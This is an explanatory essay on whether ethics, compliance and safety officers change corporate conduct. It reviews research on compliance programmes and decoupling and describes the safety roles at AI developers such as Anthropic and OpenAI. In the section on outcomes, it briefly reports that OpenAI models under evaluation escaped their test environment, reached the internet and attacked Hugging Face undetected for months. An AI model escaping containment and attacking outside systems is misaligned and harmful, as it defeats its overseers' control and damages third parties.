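# Whether dedicated ethics officer roles change outcomes inside AI developers

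## What ethics, compliance and safety officers do

An ethics and compliance officer is a senior employee whose main job is to prevent, detect and respond to breaches of the law or the company's own rules. The title may be chief compliance officer, chief ethics officer, or a combination of the two. Banks also have chief risk officers, who measure what the bank could lose and set limits on it. European Union law requires many organisations to have a data protection officer, who oversees their handling of personal information. Since about 2023, AI developers (companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that train advanced general-purpose AI models) have created similar posts for safety leads. A safety lead, whatever their exact title, is responsible for assessing and reducing harm from the company's models. Because these posts are new, most of the evidence on whether such people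 change what their employers do comes from other industries.

### The established roles

Compliance officers spend much of their week answering questions and keeping records. A sales manager might ask whether the company may pay for a government customer's trip. Staff might report two complaints through the hotline, a phone line or web form for reporting misconduct, and the officer has to find an investigator for one of them. The officer might also need to arrange a background check on a new distributor abroad before anyone signs the contract, follow up with engineers who have not taken the annual training, and send figures to the board's audit committee by Friday.

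The Practice's *The Chief Compliance Officer* (2016), an article based on interviews with 70 compliance officers and general counsels (companies' chief lawyers), says that outsiders can see little of what the function does, since the words "compliance and ethics" mean different things at different companies. Many of the officers had trained as lawyers but no longer acted as lawyers. One had to warn colleagues that their conversations were not privileged, so a court could later order the company to reveal them, and that they should go to someone else for legal advice. Others had noticed that the lack of privilege made people afraid to talk to them or invite them to meetings. This is a problem because, as many of the officers stressed, they need employees to confide in them to catch trouble early.

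Officers also spend time defending their job. *Ethics and compliance officers face challenges to their legitimacy, study finds* (Diepenbrock, 2017) describes interviews with 40 officers by Niki den Nieuwenboer of the University of Kansas and colleagues at Pennsylvania State University. When officers do well, nothing goes wrong, which makes it hard to justify a budget. Some avoided the word "ethics" and talked about integrity or business principles instead. Some reported how many staff they had trained or how many calls the hotline had received, though den Nieuwenboer pointed out that a rise in calls could mean either that the programme is working or that behaviour is getting worse.

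A bank's chief risk officer works more with quantities. The officer's staff estimate how much the bank would lose if borrowers defaulted or markets fell, and compare the estimates with limits the bank has set in advance. When a trading desk goes over its limit, the officer tells it to cut the position or takes the matter to a committee of senior executives. The officer may also review a new type of loan before the bank offers it, and brief the board on the largest exposures. Most of these risks are legal to take, so the officer mainly checks whether the bank is taking more of them than it decided to.

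The data protection officer has the narrowest job of the three, and the law defines it. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied across the European Union since 2018, public authorities and organisations whose core business involves monitoring people on a large scale or processing sensitive data about them must have one. The officer advises on the law, checks that the organisation follows it and deals with the regulator. In a typical week, the officer might review a planned app that tracks its users' location, handle a complaint from a customer who wants a copy of their records, and advise on a leak that the organisation may have to report within 72 hours.

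### Why the roles spread in the United States

In the 1980s, investigators and journalists found that defence contractors had overcharged the American government, in some cases billing hundreds of dollars for ordinary tools and fittings. In 1986, a presidential commission led by David Packard urged the contractors to govern themselves better. A group of large contractors responded that year by forming the Defense Industry Initiative, whose members promised to write codes of conduct, train staff in them and give employees a way to report violations.

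The US Sentencing Commission, the federal agency that writes sentencing rules for judges, gave companies in every industry a financial reason to do something similar. Its 1991 guidelines for organisations tied the fine for a federal crime to what the company had done to prevent it. The judge starts from a base fine, in general the largest of three figures: the company's gain from the offence, the loss that the offence caused, and an amount from a table that ranks offences by seriousness. Next the judge works out a culpability score. The score starts at 5 points. It rises if, for example, senior managers took part, and falls by 3 points if the company had an effective compliance programme. Each score corresponds to a lowest and a highest multiplier:

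fine range = base fine × (lowest multiplier to highest multiplier)

The multipliers are 1 and 2 at 5 points, and 0.4 and 0.8 at 2 points. For a company with a base fine of $10 million and no other adjustments, a compliance programme therefore lowers the range of fines from $10–20 million to $4–8 million.

To have its fine reduced, a company had to put specific senior people in charge of the programme, so the rule led companies to create these jobs. The offence itself did not disqualify the programme, since otherwise no convicted company could have qualified. But a company could lose the reduction for other reasons, such as waiting unreasonably long to report the crime to the government.

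Congress added to the pressure with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, after the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. The act required the audit committees of listed companies to set up a confidential, anonymous channel for employees' concerns about accounting, and required the companies to disclose whether they had a code of ethics for their senior finance staff. Congress also told the Sentencing Commission to review its guidelines for organisations.

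The resulting 2004 revision matters most for the role. The Commission now spoke of a "compliance and ethics program" and expected companies to promote a culture of ethical conduct as well as obedience to the law. The board had to understand and oversee the programme. The 1991 text had already required a responsible person, and the revision added that whoever ran the programme from day to day must have adequate resources, appropriate authority and direct access to the board or one of its committees.

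Companies also created compliance departments because other companies had them. A general counsel quoted in The Practice recalled that several of the first companies with separate compliance departments had created them while resolving "a major mishap or high-profile problem". Once enough large companies had such a department, it looked like best practice, and a company without one had to justify its absence. How much power the officers had remained unsettled. In March 2009, a few months after the financial crash, the research institute RAND brought officers, academics and government representatives together in Washington. RAND's *Perspectives of Chief Ethics and Compliance Officers* (2009) records that participants were still discussing what government might do to empower the officers.

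### Preventing, finding and blocking

An officer can change an outcome by preventing a breach, finding one, or blocking a decision. Suppose an AI developer has promised to test whether each new model can help someone make biological weapons before releasing it. The officer might prevent a breach by getting the test scheduled early enough that nobody is tempted to skip it. If the team skips it anyway, the officer might find out from an audit or a worried employee, and have the model withdrawn or the test done late. Or the officer might refuse to approve the release until the results are in. The power to block a decision by withholding approval is called sign-off authority. Many officers do not have it and can only advise.

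Prevention, detection and blocking leave different kinds of evidence, which is a large part of why officers' effect is hard to measure. Successful prevention leaves no breach to record. Successful detection raises the number of known breaches, so a company with a good officer can look worse on paper than a company with a poor one. Blocks are the easiest to see, at least from inside the company, but an officer with a credible veto may rarely need to use it, because colleagues fix problems before asking for approval.

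Diepenbrock cites Volkswagen and Wells Fargo as evidence that a company with an ethics and compliance officer can still have a major scandal. At both companies, the damage seems to have come from employees who cut corners under pressure to meet performance standards. Almost none of them would have needed training to know that this was wrong. To prevent it, an officer would have had to change the targets, but ethics officers usually don't control sales or engineering targets.

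### The equivalents at AI developers

A safety lead at an AI developer usually works mainly on the safety framework, the company's published policy on which model risks it tests for and what it will do about them. Anthropic published the first version of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. In that version, Anthropic promised to appoint a Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), the employee responsible for carrying out the policy, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI).

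The entries for Anthropic and OpenAI are based on sources from 2024 to 2026. The entries for the other four companies describe the situation between 2023 and 2025, and the people in these posts change often.

- **Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Officer.** Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the chief science officer, took over from another co-founder, Sam McCandlish, in October 2024, as the website AI Productivity reported.
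- **OpenAI, head of safety.** Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems in July 2026, when Johannes Heidecke left, according to TNW's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* (2026). By August a spokesperson was calling Jain "our head of safety".
- **OpenAI, chief compliance officer.** OpenAI (2024) announced the appointment of Scott Schools, a former associate deputy attorney general, in October 2024. A business directory, The Official Board's *Scott Schools*, still listed Schools in the post in mid-2026.
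- **Microsoft, chief responsible AI officer.** Natasha Crampton, a lawyer, held this title in 2025.
- **Google DeepMind.** Several people shared the work in 2025. Anca Dragan led research on AI safety and alignment, and the co-founder Shane Legg led an internal council on the safety of highly capable AI.
- **Meta.** The company's 2025 safety framework left release decisions to a leadership team and did not name a single responsible officer.
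- **xAI.** Dan Hendrycks, who directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, became an adviser to the company in 2023. An outside adviser is not an officer of the company.

These jobs differ more than one would expect from their titles. OpenAI has one person deal with dangerous models and another deal with compliance. Anthropic gave the role of Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) to an executive who already had another large job, so it is more a designated responsibility than a dedicated post. The RSO still has broad duties. Under the third version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the RSO reviews major contracts, proposes changes to the policy, receives reports of noncompliance and approves relevant decisions on developing and deploying models. On paper, the RSO can therefore prevent problems, find them and block those decisions. The policy doesn't name the RSO, so outsiders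 depend on announcements to learn who holds the role.

### What counts as an outcome

For a bank or a manufacturer, researchers can count fines, lawsuits and corrected accounts. AI developers have a shorter record and are subject to fewer laws, so the outcomes worth tracking are broken safety commitments, releases before testing was finished, serious incidents and concealed risks.

Broken commitments range from trivial to grave. Anthropic's public page on its policy (2026) includes its own account of where it fell short in the first year. One round of evaluations was three days late. Some tests left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts, so they could have understated what the model could do. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. The flawed tests deserve more attention than the delay, because understating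 a model's ability could lead a company to clear a dangerous model. They also show why it can be hard to tell whether a company released a model before it finished testing, since it may have run every test on its list without running them all properly.

Incidents are easier to recognise. In 2026, OpenAI models under evaluation escaped their test environment, reached the open internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts much of the world's open-source AI software. According to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), the breakout ran for months before anyone caught it. OpenAI then disclosed it at Black Hat, a security conference. It would have been a concealed risk if OpenAI had kept the event, or a test result pointing towards it, from its board, regulators or the public. Concealed risks are by nature undercounted.

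Even a good outcome may be weak evidence of the officer's influence. In August 2026 OpenAI slowed work on its next model after finding that the model's cyber capabilities had reached what the company called a critical threshold. A safety lead's job is to bring about decisions like this, but TNW notes that OpenAI has not said who made it, so outsiders cannot credit it to Jain, the chief executive or anyone else.

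Much of the conduct on this list is lawful, or was until recently. A safety lead who objects to it often can't cite a law, as a compliance officer who finds a bribe can, and has only the company's own promise, which the company can rewrite. Anthropic (2026) described its policy as a "voluntary framework" when it announced the third version in February 2026. After the late evaluations, Anthropic lengthened the interval between rounds from three months to six, partly to avoid rushed work. That may well have been sensible, but a company can't change a legal deadline this way. In its original policy, Anthropic also committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place in time. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a critical essay, says the third version dropped many earlier commitments, including one not to go ahead when doing so would be dangerous,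 and asks how far this broke promises that other people had relied on. Holden Karnofsky, who advocated the change inside Anthropic, considers the earlier strategy of specific commitments a mistake. Someone who counts only breaches of the current text will miss the commitments that a company removed before it could break them.

The chief risk officer is the closer precedent, since a bank also partly chooses its own loss limits, although bank supervisors examine them. AI developers are moving some way towards similar outside oversight. GovAI notes that frameworks like Anthropic's served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. SB 53, in force since January 2026, lets the state seek civil penalties from a large developer that fails to follow its own published framework. The developer may still change the framework if it publishes the new version with its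 reasons. A safety lead in California can now cite the law to oppose breaking a commitment in the framework, but not to oppose withdrawing that commitment.

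## Whether companies with an officer have less misconduct

Researchers have compared companies with and without ethics programmes since the 1980s, and the results depend on how misconduct is measured. Employees of companies with a programme report seeing less misconduct. Regulators' records show no such difference, and a few comparisons find more violations at companies whose programmes look stronger. Hardly any of these studies separate the officer's effect from that of the code of conduct, training and hotline that usually come with one, so they are better evidence about programmes than about the role.

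### What employees see

In 2015, Muel Kaptein published a study of 5,065 employees of American companies, who reported which of nine ethics programme components their employer had and how often they had observed unethical behaviour. Employees saw less of it at companies with a programme than at companies without one, and the more components a programme had, the less they saw. Policies for holding rule-breakers accountable had the strongest relationship with good behaviour, while background checks on job applicants had no relationship with it.

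Kaptein found that an ethics office was only indirectly related to less misconduct, as were a hotline and incentives for good conduct. A code of ethics, training, accountability policies, monitoring and investigations were directly related. Kaptein therefore recommended that companies adopt those five first and then appoint an officer.

That indirect relationship has two possible explanations. The officer may reduce misconduct by running the training and making sure that investigations happen, in which case the role matters a good deal, even though the direct statistical link is with the training and the investigations. Or companies that take ethics seriously may adopt every component of an ethics program, with the officer adding little. A survey of this kind can't distinguish between these explanations, partly because companies so often have several components at once. When Kaptein surveyed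 12,196 Americans in 2008, 82% said their employer had a code of ethics, 76% said it trained staff in the code, and 56% said it had a senior ethics or compliance officer. A clean test of the role would need companies that have an officer and no other component, and there are probably few of them.

The same employees reported on both the programme and the misconduct. Someone who likes their employer may remember more training and fewer lies, which would produce a correlation even if the programme had no effect.

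The profession's own surveys show larger gaps. According to the Ethics Research Center (2015), 33% of workers at large companies with effective ethics and compliance programmes had observed misconduct, against more than 62% at large companies without them. The average for all large companies was almost 51%, which implies that about four in ten of these workers were at a company with an effective programme. If a programme is rated effective partly because employees trust it, a company whose employees have just seen a manager falsify a report will tend to be rated lower, whatever its ethics staff did. Companies without an effective programme may also have had an ethics officer.

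The same body, then called the Ethics Resource Center, had argued some years earlier that well-placed officers "can and do make a difference". It made this claim in *Leading Corporate Integrity*, which it wrote with several associations in the field, and cited its own 2005 survey of employees as evidence. It also warned that an officer who is there only for show probably does more harm than good, especially in difficult times. That is plausible, since employees may stop looking out for problems once they think somebody else is doing it, but the survey doesn't seem to test it.

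Ethics programmes may also work better in some companies than the average suggests. Ethical Systems' *The Ethics "Fix"* summarises research by Ann Tenbrunsel and colleagues on 974 employees of for-profit organisations. Formal measures such as ethics training and advice lines were associated with less deception only where employees were under strong informal pressure to break the rules, and added little where informal norms were already honest. Employees of an AI developer racing a competitor to release a model are probably under such pressure, so average results may be a poor guide to that company. This research also relies on employees' reports, and it concerns training and advice lines more than officers.

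Studying the same workforce over time is better than comparing different companies at one moment. Warren, Gaspar and Laufer (2015) studied bank employees before and after the bank introduced formal ethics training. Two years after a single session, they still found improvements, including that employees observed less unethical behaviour. Other changes at the bank during those two years could have contributed. Nobody seems to have done a similar study of employees before and after their company appointed an ethics officer.

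### What regulators record

Official records of violations don't depend on what employees remember. The legal scholar Krawiec (2003) looked for large studies that tested whether the kind of programme recommended in the American sentencing guidelines reduces lawbreaking. She found three, and none supported the idea.

In the oldest study, from 1987, M. Cash Mathews compared the codes of conduct of 485 corporations with the actions that four federal agencies took against them between 1973 and 1980, and found little relationship. Some kinds of code, such as those that mentioned protecting the company's reputation or required employees to sign statements of compliance, were associated with more violations. One explanation Mathews offered was that executives at law-abiding companies may not feel the need to convince others of their good name. These records end before the defence industry's reforms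 of 1986, so they provide very little evidence about modern compliance officers.

McKendall and Wagner (1997), in *Motive, Opportunity, Choice, and Corporate Illegality*, analysed 80 American industrial companies. Companies in less profitable industries had more detected serious violations of federal environmental law. Ethical climate was related to serious violations only in combination with other factors, including the company's size and how decentralised it was.

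Critics of compliance programmes most readily cite a 2002 study by Marie McKendall, Beverly DeMarr and Catherine Jones-Rikkers, which followed companies over time and compared their ethics programmes with their violations of Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) rules. OSHA is the federal workplace safety agency. Krawiec reports that the programmes had no effect on violations overall. The one robust finding was that companies with more of the recommended programme had more wilful and repeat violations. A violation is wilful if the employer knowingly disregarded the law or was plainly indifferent to workers' safety, and repeat if OSHA has already cited the employer for something similar. Because managers are more likely to know about these violations than others, the researchers speculated that companies were using the programmes to hide managers' involvement or to limit what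 the company would have to pay for deliberate lawbreaking.

A less sinister possibility is that companies build ethics programmes because inspectors have caught them before. A company can only commit a repeat violation if it has already been caught. Following companies over time helps with this problem but doesn't remove it if a bad safety record lasts for years.

McKendall and her colleagues measured every part of the recommended programme except the appointment of a specific person to run it, so the best-known negative result on ethics programmes didn't test the effect of an officer. It suggests that codes, training and hotlines did little for workplace safety at these companies, but leaves open whether someone with real responsibility would have made them work better.

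In *To control or to compromise*, Liu, Xu and Liu (2021) compared companies by the chief compliance officer's rank in the management team and counted violations of the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, the American law against bribing foreign officials. Companies with a higher-ranked officer were more likely to have violations. Liu and colleagues concluded that promoting the officer can make a company's compliance policies more aggressive, so that the officer acts as a compromise rather than a control. This contradicts the profession's advice, and if it is right, boards should worry about promoting their compliance chief. But all of these companies had someone leading compliance, so the study compares ranks rather than companies with and without an officer. The result also has other possible explanations.

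### Which companies appoint officers

A company that has just been caught paying bribes has more reason than a company with a clean record to appoint a senior compliance officer or promote its existing one. Anyone who compares the two will find more bribery at the company with the senior officer, even if the officer is doing good work. This is a selection effect, a misleading comparison that arises because companies that appoint officers already differ from those that do not.

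Selection can also make the officer look more effective than they are. A chief executive who cares about honesty may appoint an ethics officer and also promote honest managers, set realistic sales targets and fire people who cheat. Employees would then see less misconduct for reasons that have little to do with the officer. This second kind of selection probably affects Kaptein's survey more, and the first kind the enforcement records, which could partly explain why their results differ.

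Delay makes the problem worse, because punishment can come years after the offence. *The Corporate Compliance Function* (Bannier, Bauer and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of Volkswagen, which was punished in 2017 for breaking emissions rules years earlier. By 2017 its compliance system was certainly much stronger than during the offence, so a researcher who compared each year's fines with that year's compliance system would find that strong compliance goes with enormous fines. The researcher could instead compare fines with the compliance system from a few years earlier, but would have to guess the right number of years for each case.

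Selection is a serious problem for the bribery result. Liu and colleagues also found that auditors charged more to companies with a higher-ranked compliance chief, even when there had been no violation. They took this as a sign that auditors recognise the risk in promoting the officer. It seems at least as likely that auditors charge more when a company does a lot of business in countries where bribery is common, and that such companies also want a senior compliance chief. In that case, the bribery risk led to both the higher fees and the higher rank.

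Criminal sentencing records also can't show how often compliance programmes work. Between 1996 and 2012, American federal courts sentenced 3,435 organisations and reduced the penalty for an effective compliance programme only three times. But a company whose programme prevents a crime never reaches court, and when a crime does occur, prosecutors can decline to charge a company with a good programme, settle with it, or charge only the employees responsible. The companies that get sentenced are therefore mostly those whose programmes neither prevented the crime nor persuaded prosecutors to take one of these other routes.

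### How finding more can look like doing worse

An officer may also change how much misconduct comes to light. The detection effect is a rise in recorded misconduct because more of it is found, even if less of it happens. The arithmetic is simple:

recorded breaches = true breaches × share found

Take an invented company that appoints a capable officer. The officer improves the training and sets up a hotline that employees trust.

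| | Before the officer | After the officer |
|---|---|---|
| True breaches | 100 | 70 |
| Share found | 20% | 40% |
| Recorded breaches | 20 | 28 |

If a company found 20 of its 100 breaches before appointing an officer, and 28 of 70 afterward, recorded misconduct would rise by 40% while true misconduct fell by 30%. In this example the detection rate doubles from 20% to 40%, but recorded misconduct would rise as long as the company found more than about 29% of the 70 breaches.

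The error can also run the other way. Suppose a different officer does nothing to prevent breaches but treats people who report them as troublemakers. If there are still 100 breaches but the share found falls from 20% to 10%, recorded cases fall from 20 to 10, and the officer appears to have halved misconduct.

How much the effect distorts a study depends on who finds the misconduct. OSHA sends its own inspectors, so an ethics programme has limited influence on how many violations they record, although employees' complaints prompt some inspections. Foreign bribery is harder for an outsider to spot, so American prosecutors rely partly on companies to investigate themselves and report what they find in return for lighter treatment. A powerful compliance chief is more likely to find a suspicious payment and persuade the board to report it, and the case then enters the data as a violation. This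 is a second innocent explanation for Liu and colleagues' result. Surveys of employees avoid some of the problem, since people can see misconduct that nobody records. But training can teach employees to recognise misconduct that they used to think was normal.

AI developers find many of their own problems, so how carefully they check could have a large effect on how many are counted. A developer that never checked its evaluations would have no lapses to disclose, so it would look better on a simple count than Anthropic, which has disclosed some.

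### Using share prices instead

Bannier and colleagues tried to avoid these problems by studying share prices instead of counting violations. They reasoned that if a compliance system makes disasters less likely, the company's shares should have fewer very bad days. Their sample was 150 listed German companies from 2014 to 2018, which gave at most 750 yearly observations.

To measure compliance, the researchers checked each company's annual report for 24 items, including a chief compliance officer, a code of conduct, an anonymous channel for whistleblowers and audits by an outside firm. An item counted only if two people independently agreed that the report described it. The median score rose from 7 in 2014 to 12 in 2018. Companies in the DAX 30, then the index of Germany's largest listed companies, averaged about 15, while the smaller companies in the SDAX averaged about 7.

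One measure of risk was value at risk, here the daily loss that a share exceeds on only 5% of trading days. It averaged 2.9%. Each extra compliance item was associated with a value at risk 7% to 10% lower in relative terms. Expected shortfall, the average loss on those worst days, was 8% to 13% lower. These differences were larger among the 27 financial companies.

The ranges come from two statistical methods with different weaknesses. The first compares each company with itself over time, which removes fixed differences between companies, such as their industry, but it can be biased if a company's past risk affects its present compliance. The second uses earlier levels of risk to deal with that feedback, but relies on assumptions of its own. Under certain conditions, the true effect should lie between the two estimates. Bannier and colleagues also point out that if riskier companies add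 more compliance, that would make compliance look worse, so it can't explain the link they found between compliance and lower risk.

They then sorted the 24 items into groups that tended to occur together. Most of the reduction in share-price risk came from one group, which contained the compliance officer, the code, training, internal controls, risk assessments, checks on business partners and the anonymous internal channel. A group that covered compliance culture and the tone set by top managers had no clear relationship with share-price risk. This mildly supports having an officer, but the result is for the whole group, and a company could come close to a high score in that group without one.

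For lenders, however, the cost of insuring a company's debt against default for one year rose by about 0.4 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) for each extra item, from an average of 6.7. Bannier and colleagues think this is because compliance costs money every year, while a lender with a short-term loan gains little from avoiding a rare disaster. The items behind the increase were mostly commitments to outside standards and external reporting channels.

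The size of the share-price effect is a reason for caution. Bannier and colleagues calculate that the five-point rise in the median score would cut value at risk by almost half. But most bad days for a share follow from poor sales, changes in interest rates or a fall in the whole market, not from lawbreaking. It is hard to believe that mentioning five more compliance items in an annual report, or even adopting them, could remove so much of that risk. The estimate probably also includes the effect of something else that changed at these companies. Even a perfect estimate would only measure what investors stand to lose. A company can harm the public a great deal without its shares falling if nobody finds out or the harm is legal.

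### Officers for sustainability and diversity

Two studies of similar roles come closer to isolating the effect of making one person responsible. Ruchunyi Fu, Yi Tang and Guoli Chen (2020) studied chief sustainability officers, the executives in charge of a company's environmental and social conduct, at large American companies in the S&P 500 between 2005 and 2014. Companies with such an officer in the top management team did more that outside raters considered socially responsible and less that they considered irresponsible. The reduction in irresponsible conduct was larger. Fu, Tang and Chen explain this by arguing that an executive with this job draws colleagues' attention away from other matters and towards social problems.

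That is close to what a safety lead in the top team might do. Selection is again the weakness, because a company that already wants to behave better is more likely to create the post. Raters also rely partly on what companies publish about themselves, which the sustainability officer often oversees, so some of the improvement could be better reporting.

The strongest evidence that putting someone in charge can matter comes from Alexandra Kalev, Frank Dobbin and Erin Kelly (2006), who studied diversity, not misconduct. They combined a survey of employment practices with the workforce figures that 708 private American workplaces had filed with the federal government between 1971 and 2002. They measured the share of managers who were white women, Black women or Black men. Diversity training and rating managers on diversity were least effective at raising that share. Mentoring and networking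 programmes had modest effects. The broadest gains followed when employers made somebody responsible, by appointing full-time diversity staff, setting up a committee or adopting an affirmative action plan. Appointing staff raised each group's odds of being in management by roughly 10% to 15%.

This design avoids many of the other studies' weaknesses. Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly could compare the same workplace before and after it adopted a measure. There is also little detection effect, because a workplace has to report all of its managers whether or not it has a diversity officer. Selection could still affect the results, since an employer may appoint diversity staff when it has already decided to promote more women. The survey also relied on people remembering when their employer had introduced each practice.

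They also found that training, mentoring and networking worked better at workplaces where someone was responsible for diversity. This fits the more favourable reading of Kaptein's survey, in which the officer matters mostly by making other measures work. It would also help explain why McKendall and her colleagues found no benefit from programmes when their analysis left out who ran them. But a diversity officer has a measurable goal and can show a manager the figures every year. An ethics officer who tries to prevent unknown breaches has no such number. Some of a safety lead's work is more like the diversity officer's. If the list of promised tests is a good one, the lead can count how many the company completed before it released a model.

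### A rule that forced firms to appoint someone

The best way to avoid selection bias would be to study companies whose own history didn't determine whether they got an officer. Regulators are unlikely to assign officers by lottery, but a new legal requirement can come close, because firms then appoint officers whether or not they have had a scandal. Economists call this a natural experiment.

In 2003 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US investment markets, adopted compliance rules for investment funds and the advisers who manage other people's money. *Investment company and investment adviser compliance programs* explains that each fund and adviser had until 5 October 2004 to put its compliance policies in writing and appoint a chief compliance officer to administer them. Brokerage firms that belonged to NASD, the industry's self-regulator, already had to name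 a chief compliance officer from January 2002, according to the law firm Wiggin.

No published study seems to use either requirement to measure what the officers achieved. Comparing violations before and after 2004 wouldn't be enough, because the SEC's resources for finding them also changed. In early 2003 Congress raised the SEC's budget from $548 million to $716 million, which Wiggin notes would pay for 710 more lawyers, accountants and examiners. With that many more people looking, the SEC could well have found more violations even if advisers were behaving better, which would be the detection effect on the regulator's side.

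A better design would compare firms that had to appoint an officer with firms that already had one:

estimated effect = change among firms that had to appoint − change among firms that already had an officer

Suppose, using invented numbers, that known violations rose from 5 to 6 per 100 firms in the first group and from 4 to 6 in the second, because the SEC was inspecting everyone more closely. Violations rose by 1 where the officer was new and by 2 where nothing had changed, so the estimate is that the new officers prevented about 1 violation per 100 firms. This estimate is valid only if violations would otherwise have risen by the same amount in both groups, and a new officer who reports problems to the SEC could still distort it. Small advisers registered only with a state could also serve as the comparison group, since the rule didn't cover them.

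Even a careful study could measure only the combined effect of written policies, an annual review and an officer, because the rule required all three at once. Many firms may also have changed little. The law firm Pickard and Djinis told the SEC in a 2003 comment that the proposal was mostly consistent with the industry's best practices and shouldn't impose substantial new burdens. If most firms already had somebody doing the job, the rule created few new officers to study.

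Some compliance officers hold the role in name only, because a firm can meet a legal duty to name an officer by giving the title to someone already there. Bloomberg Law's *The Controversy Over Compliance Officer Liability* quotes SEC commissioner Luis Aguilar's summary of the agency's cases against compliance officers. In the vast majority, the officer also had another role, such as founder, sole owner or chief executive. A sole owner who is also the compliance officer has to report misconduct to themselves. These cases don't show that officers with two jobs are more likely to break the rules. Many small advisers have only a few employees, so officers with two jobs may also be common among advisers that never get into trouble.

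### Why AI incidents don't settle it yet

No published study appears to test whether AI developers with a safety lead or an ethics officer have fewer incidents. The latest comparison above came out in 2021, before most AI developers had created these posts. Later work on banks has looked more closely at whom risk officers answer to and how they are paid, but it concerns financial risk.

Comparing AI developers with and without a safety lead would be hard, because there are very few leading companies and most of them have somebody responsible for safety. Suppose, though, that three of six companies had a safety lead, and that exactly three of the six had a serious incident in some year. The result most favourable to safety leads would be that all three incidents happened at companies without one. There are 20 ways to pick three companies out of six, so if safety leads made no difference, this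 would still happen by chance one time in 20. That result would be only modest evidence, and it would be weakened further by differences in how capable the companies' models are, how many people use them and how closely outsiders watch the companies.

Incident counts also depend on what companies notice and disclose. OpenAI took months to notice its models' escape from their test environment, and a developer with weaker monitoring might never have noticed. California's SB 53 requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, which should make disclosure less voluntary but won't reveal incidents that companies fail to notice.

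Researchers could learn more for now by following individual decisions inside one company. For each planned release, they could record which tests the safety framework required, which the company had finished, what the safety lead recommended and what happened next. If release dates regularly moved after the safety lead objected, and rarely moved otherwise, that would be fairly good evidence of the lead's influence. Companies would have to let an outsider see the cases in which they overruled the safety lead, which are the records they have the least reason to share.

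## How the role can exist without changing conduct

A company can appoint an ethics officer, give them staff, and operate almost exactly as before. Sociologists call this decoupling, a gap between a formal structure and what the organisation does or achieves. It may be one reason why companies with ethics programmes don't have clearly better records than companies without them, because researchers who count ethics officers include those with no power.

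### Why a company adopts a structure and keeps it apart from its work

In *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that an organisation needs investors, customers and governments to trust it. They said it can win that trust by having the departments and procedures that people in its field consider proper, whether or not these help with the work.

Suppose prosecutors catch several manufacturers paying bribes abroad, and investors and customers start to expect any well-run manufacturer to have a chief compliance officer. They can quickly check for one on a company's website, but they can't easily check what its sales agents offer foreign officials. A manufacturer therefore gets most of the credit as soon as it announces the appointment. If it also stopped paying bribes, it would lose contracts and gain little further credit, because hardly anybody outside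 would notice. So the company keeps its sales targets, tells the officer about contracts after signing them, and avoids commissioning an audit that might show how little has changed.

In Meyer and Rowan's account, organisations also maintain the gap between their formal structure and actual practice by describing their goals in terms that don't require anyone to measure results. A hospital can aim to treat patients rather than cure them, and a school can aim to produce students regardless of how much they learn. An ethics office that aims to promote integrity can similarly avoid having its results measured.

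Lauren Edelman applied this reasoning to the law in *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures* (1992). The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination in employment but left employers a lot of room to decide what compliance meant. Edelman used a survey of 346 American organisations to trace how employers responded. Many created equal opportunity offices and written rules, which they could show to others. As these spread, they became the normal way to comply, so employers had helped set the standard by which they were judged. Edelman did not think such offices were always just for show, because the people who work in them may come to care about the law's aims and push for them from inside.

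Decoupling also doesn't require anyone to be dishonest. For *Faking it or muddling through?*, Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012) interviewed 359 people inside and outside 17 multinational companies. Companies under identical pressures separated policy from practice in different ways and for different reasons. When the centre didn't coordinate how local units responded, some gaps were intentional and others arose unintentionally. At an AI developer, a safety lead might write a testing rule while engineers in another office, who have never seen it, build a release process that skips the test. Better communication could close that gap, but it would do little about a team that skips the test on purpose.

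### Policies that nobody follows and policies that don't work

A company can also carry out its policy without achieving the policy's goal. In *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, Bromley and Powell (2012) call this a gap between means and ends, and distinguish it from a gap between policy and practice, where people don't carry the policy out.

Suppose an AI developer's safety framework requires the safety lead to approve every major release. If a product team labels a much more capable model a minor update and releases it without asking, there is a gap between policy and practice. If the team does ask, and the lead runs every test on the list before approving the model, they have followed the policy. But if the tests are too weak to reveal what the model can do, the approval is weak evidence that the model is safe, and there is a gap between means and ends. Anthropic's lapses in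 the first year of its policy include a mild example of each. The late evaluations were a gap between policy and practice, and the tests that left out basic techniques were a gap between means and ends.

Bromley and Powell argue that the gap between means and ends has become more common and more consequential than the gap between policy and practice. Organisations face growing demands for accountability and transparency, which make it harder to ignore a published policy. But an auditor can confirm that a company ran a test without confirming that the test measures danger. When nobody can tell whether the means serve the end, Bromley and Powell expect organisations to build ever more complicated internal structures, reform themselves constantly and divert resources from their core goals. An AI developer might add a new review form every few months while its safety researchers spend less and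 less time on research. Frequent reform is only weak evidence of decoupling, though, because early tests of AI models were crude and a conscientious developer would also have revised them often.

An officer with enough authority can do a lot to close the first gap by checking that people follow the policy. The second is harder to close, because doing so may require knowledge that nobody has yet. For example, a safety lead can insist that engineers run a test properly, but that isn't enough if nobody knows how to design a reliable one.

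### Outside pressure and committed executives

If companies appoint officers to satisfy outsiders, the reason for an appointment should affect what the officer can do. Gary Weaver, Linda Treviño and Philip Cochran tested a similar idea in *Integrated and Decoupled Corporate Social Performance* (1999), a survey of large American companies. They distinguished between ethics measures that are part of a company's daily work and measures that the company can easily keep separate from it. A sales manager can go years without noticing an ethics office, but will notice if their annual review includes how they treat customers, because the review affects their pay.

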